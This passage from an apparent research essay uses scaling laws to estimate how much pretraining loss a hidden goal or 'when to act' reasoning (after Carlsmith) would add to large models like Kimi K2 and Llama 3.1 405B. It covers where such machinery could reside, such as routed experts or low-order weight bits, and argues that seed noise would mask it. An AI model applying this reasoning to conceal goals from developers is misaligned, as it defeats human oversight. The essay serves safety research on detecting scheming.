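In this fit, adding experts changes both the constants and the exponents of the scaling law, so the loss falls more slowly as the number of active parameters grows and faster as the amount of data grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes cases in which adding experts mainly changes the constants, not the exponents.

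The total parameter count isn't in the formula, but it can be calculated from the number of experts. Leaving embeddings aside, a model with E experts has (4 + 9E)/13 times as many total as active parameters. Kimi K2's ratio of 31 corresponds to about 45 experts. Differentiating with respect to E and converting to total parameters gives a slope of 0.011 for total parameters and 0.048 for active parameters. Removing 1% of total parameters while keeping the active count fixed therefore raises the loss by 0.00011 nats, and removing 1% of active parameters while keeping the total fixed raises it by 0.00048 nats.

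Almost all of the value of extra experts in this extrapolation comes through the data term. In the fitted law, experts stop reducing the size term once a model has about 13 billion active parameters, but they still help it learn more from its training text. The two slopes are much closer, at roughly 0.05 and 0.06, for the largest model in the experiments, which has 5 billion total and 321 million active parameters.

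Abnar and colleagues fitted a law with a different structure, which gives the opposite ranking:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is the total parameter count and S is the sparsity, the share of experts that are inactive for a given token, so 1−S is roughly the active share of the parameters. The fitted δ and γ are nearly equal (0.1603 and 0.1595), so the fourth term depends almost entirely on the active parameter count. The exponent λ is negative, so the third term shrinks as the model becomes sparser.

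If 1−S is 0.032, as Kimi K2's parameter counts suggest, the total slope is 0.044 and the active slope is 0.015. The larger total slope matches the experiments' main finding that adding parameters lowered pretraining loss more than adding computation per token.

However, the extrapolation deserves little weight. Abnar and colleagues left models with 98% sparsity out of the fit and used them as a test. The law explained 99% of the variation in loss in the fitted runs but only 68% in the test runs, and Kimi K2, at about 97% sparsity, is close to the test models. For a model with the same sparsity as Kimi K2 but about seven times as large, the formula even predicts that adding active parameters would raise the loss.

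Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, gave each count its own term:

L = g × (1/N^α + k/N_a^α + hN_a/N) + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/N_a^α + E

The factor g depends on how many experts are active and how many of those are shared. The term hN_a/N represents a disadvantage of making too much of the model active: with the total fixed, larger experts mean fewer of them, and the router has less choice. For Kimi K2, g is about 1.93 and the steps are:

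(g + a)/N^α = 39.98/723.8 ≈ 0.0552

(gk + c)/N_a^α = 31.10/318.7 ≈ 0.0976

ghN_a/N = 1.93 × 0.045 × 0.032 ≈ 0.0028

total slope = 0.2383 × 0.0552 + 0.0028 ≈ 0.016

active slope = 0.2383 × 0.0976 − 0.0028 ≈ 0.020

The law also made accurate predictions for models larger than those in the fit. Zhao and colleagues ran 446 experiments, used 268 of them for the fit, and checked the result on models with up to 9 billion total parameters. The average error was 0.0059 nats, compared with 0.0152 and 0.0179 for two earlier kinds of law refitted to the same runs. But the largest model in the fit had 3.4 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 is about 300 times as large.

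### An effective dense size

Tian and colleagues compared sparse models with dense ones directly. Their "efficiency leverage" is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach it. If both models train on the same amount of text, the leverage is also roughly the dense model's parameter count divided by the sparse model's active parameter count. Multiplying the leverage by the active count therefore gives an effective parameter count to use in the dense formula.

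They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and fitted

leverage = Â^(a + d log C + β log G + γ(log G)²)

C is training compute, and G again measures how finely the experts are divided. Â is the share of experts that are active plus about 0.016, a correction that limits the benefit of extreme sparsity. The exponent is negative, so leverage rises as the active share falls. Leverage also rises with compute. For a model with 3.1% of its experts active, the published coefficients reproduce the predicted leverage of just over 7 at 10^22 operations if the logarithm of C is base 10 and the logarithm of G is base 2.

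At Kimi K2's compute and active share, with experts near the best granularity, the leverage would be about 12.6, giving an effective size of 405 billion parameters. This happens to match the size of the Llama model in the earlier examples. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the experiments behind the leverage curves used at most 3 × 10^20 operations, a ten-thousandth of Kimi K2's compute. The leverage predicted for 10^22 operations, a shorter extrapolation, would give an effective size of about 230 billion.

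Differentiating the leverage formula for Kimi K2 shows that a 1% increase in either total or active parameters, with the other held fixed, increases the effective size by about 0.55%. The two effects add up to more than 1% because a larger active count also means more compute, which raises the leverage.

The next table compares the results for Kimi K2. Each loss increase is for a 1% reduction. The Tian row combines the leverage with the corrected Chinchilla coefficients.

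| Law | Floor (nats) | 1% of total, active fixed | 1% of active, total fixed | 1% of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski | 0.47 | – | – | 0.0009 |
| Abnar | 0.94 | 0.00044 | 0.00015 | 0.00059 |
| Ludziejewski | 1.36 | 0.00011 | 0.00048 | 0.00059 |
| Zhao | 1.82 | 0.00016 | 0.00020 | 0.00036 |
| Tian, with the dense formula | 1.82 | 0.00009 | 0.00008 | 0.00017 |

Removing 1% of everything tends to raise loss more when the fitted floor is lower, as with the dense formulas. The laws of Abnar and Ludziejewski give similar values for this combined increase but differ in how much of it comes from total parameters and how much from active ones. Excluding Abnar's law, which tested poorly, 1% of total parameters is worth about 0.0001 to 0.0002 nats, close to the dense formula's value for a trillion parameters. The value of active parameters is less certain, with estimates spanning a sixfold range.

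Loss may also understate the value of active parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models usually did as well on other tasks as denser models with the same pretraining loss, but did worse on reading comprehension. They suggest reading comprehension tasks depend more on computation per token, though they had not fully tested that explanation.

### Diverting an expert

A hidden function could occupy a whole expert that ordinary text rarely needs. If the router can send that expert's usual tokens to other experts, the model has fewer total parameters for ordinary text, but each token still passes through as many useful active parameters as before. The increase in loss per weight is therefore the slope for total parameters divided by N.

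Diverting weights that process every token, such as those in attention or a shared expert, reduces both counts. The cost per weight is then

total slope/N + active slope/N_a

and because N_a is so much smaller than N, the second part dominates. These are the costs of diverting a million weights in Kimi K2:

| Law | In a routed expert (nats per token) | Always active (nats per token) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
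| Abnar | 4.4 × 10^−8 | 5.2 × 10^−7 | 12 |
| Tian, with the dense formula | 8.5 × 10^−9 | 2.7 × 10^−7 | 32 |
| Zhao | 1.6 × 10^−8 | 6.6 × 10^−7 | 41 |
| Ludziejewski | 1.1 × 10^−8 | 1.5 × 10^−6 | 136 |

Under all four laws, an always-active weight is worth at least ten times as much as a weight in a routed expert. Counting how often each weight is used gives a similar answer. In Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. If it distributes tokens evenly, each expert processes 1.8% of them, so an always-active weight is used in 56 times as many predictions as a weight in a routed expert.

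An expert in Kimi K3 has about 33 million weights in each layer, judging by the dimensions on its model card. Diverting that many weights from the routed experts of a model like Kimi K2 would raise the loss by between 3 × 10^−7 and 1.4 × 10^−6 nats. Diverting the same number of always-active weights would raise it by between 9 × 10^−6 and 5 × 10^−5 nats.

These figures are for an average expert. An expert that receives a tenth of the usual number of tokens affects a tenth as many predictions, so removing it should increase the model's loss by less, unless it handles text that no other expert can. For example, an expert that specialises in a rare language could be seldom used but hard to replace. The scaling laws can't capture these differences because their only inputs are counts.

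Training also discourages leaving an expert idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven routing, as both Ludziejewski et al. and Abnar et al. did. An expert reserved for a hidden function would have to take its share of ordinary tokens or incur that penalty. The scaling laws for text loss don't include this penalty. However, each expert learns only from the tokens sent to it, so ordinary text puts less pressure on its weights than on weights that process every token.

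The two kinds of machinery in Carlsmith's argument could use different kinds of weights. A stored goal that the model uses only occasionally could sit in a routed expert, where devoting a million weights to it would raise the loss by around 10^−8 nats. Reasoning that has to run on every token, such as checking whether the time to act has come, needs weights that are always active, and devoting a million of those to it would raise the loss by 12 to 136 times as much. If the goal is stored in a routed expert, the loss saved by making it simpler is smaller by the same factor.

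### Fewer bits per weight

Parameter counts also ignore precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. Training often uses 16 bits, but developers increasingly compress weights to 8 or 4, a process called quantisation. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training at lower precision has the same effect on loss as having fewer parameters. *QuEST* (2025), a study of training with very few bits, uses a simple version of this idea in which precision multiplies the parameter count:

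L = E + A/(N × eff(P))^α + B/D^β

A P-bit parameter is worth a fraction eff(P) of a full-precision parameter. This fraction depends on the quantisation method, and researchers estimate it for each precision from training runs.

The loss from lower precision then has the same form as the loss from diverting parameters, with eff(P) in place of 1−f. If eff(P) were one half, a 405-billion-parameter model would have the loss of one with 202.5 billion, which is 0.0121 nats higher by the corrected Chinchilla coefficients. Each remaining parameter would also matter more. The cost of diverting a small share becomes

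fαA/(N × eff(P))^α

which, for eff(P) = 0.5, is 27% higher than at full precision. So a model trained at low precision has somewhat less room for parameters that do nothing to lower the loss.

A model trained at high precision may instead have unused capacity in each weight. *QuEST* reports stable training with 1-bit weights and activations. The best balance between model size and loss was at about 4 bits, which did slightly better than 3 bits and consistently better than higher precisions. This improved on the results of Kumar and colleagues, so the estimated number of bits a weight needs depends partly on how good the quantisation method is.

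Suppose a 4-bit model reaches a lower loss than a 16-bit model that takes up the same memory and is trained on the same text. The 4-bit model has four times as many weights, so by the formula each must be worth more than a quarter of a 16-bit weight. The last twelve bits of a 16-bit weight therefore add less per bit, on average, than the first four.

The extra bits in each weight are better understood as information the weights could store than as computation the model could perform. The network multiplies each weight by its input as a single number, so it has no direct way to use the last few digits separately. A hidden function could use them only through their small combined effects on the output, which would also disturb ordinary predictions.

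Carlsmith's pointer to a goal, however, only has to be stored. He allowed one parameter per bit, so a 50-bit pointer took 50 parameters. It would fit in 13 weights at 4 bits per weight, or in four at 16 bits, though even 50 parameters was a negligible number.

Kumar and colleagues found that quantising a model after training does more damage the more data the model was trained on, and that eventually further pretraining makes the quantised model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar result by Ouyang and colleagues, that larger or undertrained models withstand low-bit quantisation better, while fully trained ones lose a significant amount of performance. Models trained on more text apparently rely more on the finer digits of their weights. This fits the Skaling law, in which more data makes each parameter more valuable,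 better than the Chinchilla formula, in which the amount of data doesn't affect a parameter's value.

Quantisation also removes the low-order digits of each weight, along with any information stored only in them. Kimi K3 has 4-bit weights, but according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot AI began training for that format only at supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from example responses. Pretraining could therefore have stored information in digits that the released model doesn't have. The model would keep that information only if fine-tuning moved it into the remaining 4 bits, where it would take up capacity needed for everything else the weights store.

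## Whether shared capacity costs as much as missing capacity

Every loss increase calculated above assumes that a network with a fraction f of its N parameters diverted to a hidden goal predicts text as well as an ordinary model with (1−f)N parameters. The scaling-law experiments don't test this assumption, because they compared separate models of different sizes, none of which had a second function.

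Experiments on networks that do two jobs can test it. They compare networks by effective parameters, meaning the size of an ordinary dense model, trained for the first job alone, that would reach the same loss. Suppose that a second function would need a share f of the parameters if it had a network to itself. Under the assumption, the first function loses the same share f of its effective parameters. More generally it loses κf, where κ (kappa) is a conversion rate, and for small f the loss rises by

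κ × fαA/N^α

The scaling-law estimate is correct if κ is 1, too high if κ is below 1, and too low if κ is above 1. A negative κ means that the second function helps the first.

### A model in which the assumption is exact

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a simple linear network for which κ is exactly 1. The network learns a mixture of regression tasks, each made up of independent features, and a network of width N can represent N features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the amount the feature reduces that task's error.

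Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. The remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it leaves out. If one unit of width goes to something useless, the lowest loss comes from dropping the least useful of the N features. A network of width N−1 would lack the same feature, so diverting a unit raises the loss exactly as much as removing it.

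When the second function itself lowers the loss slightly, the net increase in loss is smaller. If its utility is u and the feature it displaces has utility u_N, the loss rises by only u_N − u. Huang and colleagues also showed that a rare feature can keep its capacity only if its utility is at least that of the weakest common feature. Otherwise, further training eventually replaces it. In this model, a function that doesn't lower the loss can't keep its capacity.

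The result holds only if the tasks have no features in common and training can freely rearrange what the network represents, and real networks don't meet either condition.

### Reuse, interference and timing

If tasks share features, a second function can reuse features that the first already needs, and κ falls below 1. Carlsmith's 50-parameter pointer to a concept the model already has is an extreme case.

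Two functions in the same network can also interfere. The second function's weights add to signals that the first function uses as input, and training one function changes weights that the other uses. Extra capacity may be needed to limit this interference, which would raise κ above 1.

Interference seems to weaken as networks grow. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then reintroduced it in a batch that kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained more and built on it. They also added new tasks to the pretraining text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks, and their training updates for different tasks conflicted less.

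The increase in loss also depends on when the second function takes its parameters. Training a smaller model leaves out the least valuable uses of parameters, but weights taken from a finished model may be important ones. The average parameter is worth about 550 times as much as the marginal one. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the predicted loss of Llama 3.1 405B is 1.893 nats, compared with 10.37 nats for a model that gives each of 32,000 tokens equal probability. Dividing the difference by 405 billion gives an average of 2.1 × 10^−11 nats per parameter.

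A function that took over randomly chosen weights in a finished model, with no further training, could therefore raise the loss by hundreds of times the scaling-law estimate. That figure is rough, because the contributions of different weights don't simply add up. It also doesn't apply to Carlsmith's case, where the goal develops during training and the rest of the network can adjust.

### Two translation tasks in one model

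Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured effective parameters directly. They trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Most models learned two language pairs at once: English into German and Chinese, English into German and French, or German and Chinese into English. They varied the share of training examples from one pair, p, from 5% to 95%, and compared these models with ones trained on a single pair.

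Each language pair had at least 600 million sentences, and the models trained almost to convergence, so size was the main limit on performance. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of capacity than ordinary pretraining.

For each language pair, they fitted

L = β_p/N^α + L∞

where L∞ is the irreducible loss. Changing p changed β_p but had no clear effect on α or L∞. The effective parameter count is the size at which a single-pair model, with p = 1, reaches the same loss:

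β_1/N_eff^α = β_p/N^α

N_eff/N = (β_1/β_p)^(1/α)

The right-hand side doesn't contain N, so a language pair gets the same share of the model at every size. If other second functions behave the same way, a conversion rate measured in small models would also apply to large ones.

For translation out of English, a language pair with weight p in an N-parameter model performed about as well as a single-pair model with pN parameters. Two equally weighted pairs each got about half the model, so κ was close to 1. The similarity of the languages made no clear difference. German did no better when trained with French than when trained with Chinese.

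A pair with a small weight did better than this rule suggests. With 5% of the training examples, German got over 15% of the model in effective parameters, more than three times its share. Fernandes and colleagues described the shares with the curve p + c₁p^c₂(1−p)^c₃, which implies that the other pair kept at least 95%. A separate German model would have needed more than 15% of the parameters to do as well, but including German reduced the other pair's share by at most 5% of the model, so κ was below about a third.

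Translation into English benefited more from sharing, perhaps because both language pairs produce the same language. In that direction, a pair with 5% weight got more than six times its share, so κ is below about a sixth.

The estimates for small weights are less reliable than those for equal weights. The two largest models in each set were trained on too little of the minor pair to converge on it, so Fernandes and colleagues extrapolated these models' losses to 2.5 million training steps.

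### Many languages in one pretrained model

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied ordinary pretraining on text in many languages. To measure limits on capacity, they trained models of 11 sizes, from about 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on equal amounts of text in 4 to 50 languages. They also used models trained on one or two languages. For the loss in any one language, they fitted

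L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

K is the number of languages and D is the number of training tokens in the language being tested. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Since φ is positive, extra languages take up capacity. The negative ψ means the languages also help one another, so each needs slightly less text.

When the number of languages grows by a factor of r, the model must grow by a factor of r^(φ/α) to keep the size term unchanged. Longpre and colleagues calculated that four times as many languages require a model 1.4 times as large. If the model stays the same size, each language keeps 1/1.4, or 71%, of its effective parameters. Dividing the model evenly, with no sharing, would leave each language only 25%.

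When a model already has many languages, adding one reduces the effective parameters of the existing languages by about φ/α times the percentage increase in the number of languages. The exponent φ/α is about 0.24, since 4^0.24 is about 1.4. In a model with 50 languages, one more would take about 2% of the parameters if each language had its own equal share. By the fitted law, the existing languages lose only about 0.5% of their effective parameters.

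This rate is uncertain because it depends on α, which is as hard to estimate here as in the fits to English text. In separate fits to individual languages and training mixtures, Longpre and colleagues got α from 0.16 to 0.64. If φ stayed at 0.11, κ would range from 0.17 to 0.69.

*ATLAS* fits a law in which two languages with equal shares each keep about 85% of the model, but Fernandes and colleagues found that each language pair kept only about half in translation out of English. One likely reason is that they trained their models almost to convergence, which left little unused capacity to share. Frontier models train for much longer relative to their size than Chinchilla did, so the less favourable result may apply to them too.

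Longpre and colleagues found interference between languages, but measured it in training text rather than parameters. They compared models with 2 billion parameters trained on two languages with models trained on one, and estimated how much text each needed to reach the same loss. On average, a two-language model needed about 12% more text in the target language if the two languages shared a script, and about 20% more if they didn't. For pairs that interfered, the penalty was smaller in larger models.

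### Text, speech and images

Modalities such as text, speech and images have less in common than languages do. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including code and molecules. They fitted their laws to models with 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters and trained larger ones as a test. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, the law is

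L = ½(L₁ + L₂) − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, each with all N parameters. C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms represent competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow.

Aghajanyan and colleagues say that two modalities compete when these last terms are larger than C. They compare against two full-sized models, so competition shows only that κ is above zero, not that the scaling-law cost is too low. The modalities would count as competing even if each performed as though it had half the model, which is what κ = 1 implies.

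For speech and text, the law predicted that competition would end at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens. It did better than separate speech and text models of the same size, so κ, averaged over the two modalities, was negative. The conversion rate falls as the model grows in this law, but not in the one for translation.

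The constant C may reflect how the researchers assembled the data as well as how the model shares its capacity. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) points out that earlier studies never varied the number of paired examples, such as an image with its caption, while keeping the total data fixed. In the paper's experiments, the share of paired examples had a large effect on loss.

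In one of these experiments, a small network learned to read digits from images and recordings, including one digit that required combining the two. When all the paired examples came first, the network learned to combine them but lost that ability by the end of training, after seeing no more of them.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted a law in which the effective parameter count appears explicitly. They ran 268 experiments on text, images and audio, using mixtures of experts with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters. For each modality,

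N_eff = N × e^(c(1−h))

where h is that modality's share of the training data and c is a fitted constant. When the other modalities have a small share x, the effective count is about (1 + cx)N. The missing-equals-diverted assumption would make it (1−x)N if each modality's share of capacity matched its share of the data. A value of c = −1 therefore corresponds to κ = 1, and a positive c means that the other modalities add effective capacity.

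Khandelwal and colleagues found that text and images interfere with each other and that images interfere strongly with audio, while audio has almost no effect on the other two. But these differences come from the data term. The size term uses only the combined share of the other modalities, because a version with a separate constant for each pair overfitted the runs, so the audio result doesn't show that audio takes up little capacity.

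They also tested adding new functions to a finished model, by continuing to train a text-only model with 8.3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of mixed data. When 40 billion of those tokens were text, the text loss ended close to the law's prediction. When only 10 billion were, it rose sharply and didn't settle. Adding a large second function late, without enough continued training on the first, can therefore raise the loss on the first more than a law fitted to joint training predicts.

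### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, which removes capacity without putting it to another use. In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) gradually removed the smallest weights between 25% and 75% of the way through training. They trained 48 language models, covering four sizes, three training lengths and four levels of sparsity, the share of weights removed. These models ended with 1.3 million to 85 million non-zero weights. The team also ran 112 experiments on image models.

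They fitted

L = (a(1−S)^b + c)/N^α + (d/D)^β + E

where S is the sparsity and N counts only the weights that remain. Sparsity changes the multiplier of the size term and leaves α alone, as the weight of a language pair did in the translation models. *Q-Sparse* (2024) gives a similar law for networks in which many activations, rather than weights, are zero.

Frantar and colleagues used their scaling law to calculate how large a dense model would have to be to match a sparse one trained on the same data. A language model with half its weights removed performs like a dense model 1.59 times the size of what remains, so it keeps 1.59/2, or about 80%, of its original effective parameters.

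| Weights removed | Equivalent dense size, as a multiple of the remaining weights | Effective parameters kept | Conversion rate κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 80% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 54% | 0.61 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 33% | 0.77 |

The image models gave nearly the same multiples. Frantar and colleagues also compared their results with earlier pruning experiments on models from the Gopher family, which predict text in the usual left-to-right order. In those experiments, the largest multiple with 90% of the weights removed was 2.5, so the model kept about 25% of its effective parameters.

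For small shares, differentiating the fitted law gives the conversion rate:

κ = 1 − ab/(α(a + c))

The language-model coefficients are a = 16.8, b = 0.722, c = 45.0 and α = 0.245, so κ is about 0.20. By this estimate, removing the smallest 1% of the weights reduces the effective parameter count by only about 0.2%. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments removed either no weights or at least half of them.

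Pruning does little harm because it removes selected connections, so the pattern of zeros carries information that a smaller dense network doesn't have. Restricting which weights can be removed does more harm. When Frantar and colleagues had to keep exactly one weight in every group of four, the model retained about 40% of its effective parameters, compared with 54% when they could remove any three quarters of the weights.

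A hidden function is likely to face restrictions of this kind, since its weights must connect to one another and to the right inputs. Those weights are also nonzero and can disturb the rest of the network in a way that pruned weights can't, so 0.20 is probably too low for such a function.

Pruning late is less effective than pruning throughout training. Frantar and colleagues took image models already trained on 16 billion images and removed half their weights during additional training 5.6% as long as the original. A model pruned throughout its training could match the result with about a quarter as much data in total. Part of the gap is because the late-pruned models had little time to recover.

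A comparison between sparse and dense models is only fair if both train on the same amount of data. Cerebras reported that a pruned language model matched a dense one about five times its size, twice the advantage in the other experiments. But the sparse model had trained on more than five times as much data, and Frantar and colleagues' law predicts that it would do better because of the extra training.

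### Applying the conversion rates

The next table applies these conversion rates to Llama 3.1 405B. The last column multiplies κ by 0.000155 nats, the increase in loss from diverting 1% of the parameters under the corrected Chinchilla scaling law.

| Evidence | Second function | κ | Cost of a function needing 1% of the parameters (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes, equal weights | Translation from English into another language | About 1 | 0.000155 |
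| Fernandes, 5% weight | Translation from English into another language | Below 0.33 | Below 0.00005 |
| Fernandes, 5% weight | Translation into English from another language | Below 0.17 | Below 0.00003 |
| Longpre | One more language among many | 0.24 | 0.00004 |
| Frantar | None (removal of the smallest weights) | 0.20 | 0.00003 |
| Aghajanyan, 30 billion parameters | Speech alongside text | Below 0 | Below 0 |

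For functions that a network learns together with its main task, the scaling-law estimate of the added loss is more likely to be too high than too low. The estimate is about right for two large tasks of equal weight in a network with little spare capacity, but it seems to be three or more times too high for a minor task. The evidence that it could be too low concerns functions added late, when the network has little chance to adjust.

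Still, learning a language or a modality is a far larger task than learning a single disposition. A new language brings its own vocabulary, grammar and facts, and even the minor translation task had the equivalent of 15% of a model. None of these experiments measured a conversion rate for anything nearly as small as Carlsmith's million parameters, and variation between runs would make that very hard. Khandelwal and colleagues found that repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by up to 0.3%, while diverting 1% of Llama's parameters changes the predicted loss by only 0.008%.

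The other functions in these experiments also had their own training data, so training rewarded the network for learning them. It would not reward a hidden goal that does nothing to lower the loss. In Huang and colleagues' linear model, such a goal would lose its capacity to more useful features, even if that capacity was worth very little.

The conversion rate κ may also differ between the two kinds of machinery in Carlsmith's argument, the stored goal and the reasoning about when to act. A goal built from concepts the model already uses for prediction can reuse nearly everything it needs, so its κ should be low. The same is true of honesty, so choosing a simpler goal saves less than a count of the parameters behind each concept suggests. Reasoning about when to act can also reuse the model's general abilities, but if it runs on every token it has more chances to interfere with prediction,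 so its κ is probably higher than a stored goal's. None of these experiments measured either rate.

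## What a small difference in loss amounts to

Diverting 1% of a 405-billion-parameter model's parameters raises the loss by about 0.000155 nats per token under the corrected Chinchilla formula. Kaplan's 2020 formula gives 0.0011, the highest estimate in nats. Readers can compare these increases with the variation in loss between otherwise identical training runs, and with how quickly developers reduce it. Relating them to a model's abilities is harder, and pretraining loss is a poor guide to reward.

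### Variation between random seeds

A training run starts from random weights and processes its text in a random order. A random number generator determines both, and researchers call its starting value the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different losses.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss varies between runs for models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens of text. Across five runs that varied both the initial weights and the order of the text, the standard deviation was 0.0082 nats. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source of randomness alone produces nearly as much variation as both together, apparently because small disturbances grow during training.

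*Loopback Transformer* (2026) gives results for eight architectures with 191 million parameters, each trained with two seeds on 20 tokens per parameter. The standard transformer finished at a loss of 2.6234 nats with one seed and 2.6144 with the other, a gap of 0.0090. For the other seven architectures, the gap was between 0.0009 and 0.0067. Pooling the eight pairs gives a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0032 nats, which is enough to hide a modest improvement in design. The paper's own architecture finished 0.0047 and 0.0064 nats below the standard transformer with two seeds, but 0.0011 above it with another.

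Other small-scale experiments found variation of similar size. *SPICE* (2026) cites standard deviations of up to 0.011 for models with 134 million parameters. It also notes that researchers often train only one model per configuration because repeated runs cost too much, and it rounds its own losses to two decimal places. That rounding would usually hide the effect of diverting 1% of Llama 3.1 405B, and even diverting half the model would change the rounded loss by only 0.01 or 0.02.

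A larger test set would not remove the variation between seeds. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separated the effect of the seed from the error from testing on a limited sample of text. With 204,800 test sequences, the seed accounted for most of the uncertainty in the loss of a 50-million-parameter model.

If the standard deviation of Llama's loss across seeds were 0.0032 nats, a hidden function could use about 18% of the model's parameters before it raised the loss by one standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.0082 nats, the share would be 39%. Under Kaplan's formula, the shares fall to about 3% and 7%.

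These shares are probably too high, because the noise was measured in models at least about a thousand times smaller, and noise may shrink as models grow. At 191 million parameters, the Chinchilla formula predicts that diverting 1% of the parameters raises loss by 0.0022 nats, so diverting 1.4% would raise it by the standard deviation of 0.0032. If the noise shrank with model size as fast as this rise in loss does, it would be about 0.00022 nats at 405 billion parameters, and diverting 1.4% would still be enough to match it.

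Some indirect evidence suggests that larger models vary less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions became similar early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly became similar again. This last step was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outlying runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) used eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters and also found relatively stable perplexity on Wikipedia text.

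To detect a diversion from the loss alone, a developer would have to train many models with it and many without. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the added loss, the difference between the two averages reaches twice its standard error when each group contains

n = 8 × (s/Δ)²

runs. For a 1% diversion in a 405-billion-parameter model, s = 0.0032 gives about 3,400 runs in each group. With s = 0.00022, the number is 16, which is still far more full-sized models than any developer would train for a comparison.

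Using the same seeds in both groups might reduce the noise, but perhaps only a little, because a hidden function changes what the network computes. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), runs of a 124-million-parameter model with matched learning-rate settings and the same seeds stayed within about 0.0026 nats of one another on average, while changing one seed produced gaps at least four times as large. Those runs shared an architecture, though. The *Loopback Transformer* comparisons also matched seeds, and their differences still had a standard deviation of about 0.004 nats.

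### Days of progress

A small difference in loss can also be compared with the differences between models in developers' own records. The record that Pachocki published for OpenAI in November 2026 lists a loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models.

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

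Dividing an increase in loss by the amount loss falls each year gives the time developers would need to reverse the increase. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla coefficients except where Kaplan's formula is indicated.

| Diversion | Added loss (nats per token) | Time at the old pace | Time at the new pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of 405 billion parameters | 0.0121 | 6.6 months | 4 weeks |
| 10% of 405 billion | 0.00165 | 27 days | 3.9 days |
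| 1% of 405 billion, Kaplan's formula | 0.0011 | 18 days | 2.6 days |
| 1% of 405 billion | 0.000155 | 2.6 days | 9 hours |
| 0.1% of 1 trillion | 0.000011 | 4.5 hours | 38 minutes |
| 1 million of 1 trillion | 0.000000011 | 16 seconds | 2 seconds |

The last two rows correspond to Carlsmith's cases: ten extra steps of reasoning that fill the network's whole width, and the largest saving he expects from a simpler goal.

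These conversions are rough because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, while the added losses come from fits to the Chinchilla team's text. Code is easier to predict, and OpenAI's losses are about half the 1.89 nats that the Chinchilla formula gives for Llama. If diverting parameters raises the loss on both kinds of text by the same percentage, the times in the table should be about half as long, and a 1% diversion in the 405-billion-parameter model would amount to 1.2 days at the old pace or four hours at the new one.

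The pace is also uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokeniser that splits the same text into fewer tokens tends to raise the loss per token, which could hide progress. The held-out sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

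If the acceleration is real, it may be partly catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, neither the slower nor the faster pace is typical. The long-run average would lie between them, and so would the time that a 1% diversion is worth.

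Anthropic released its own loss record on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

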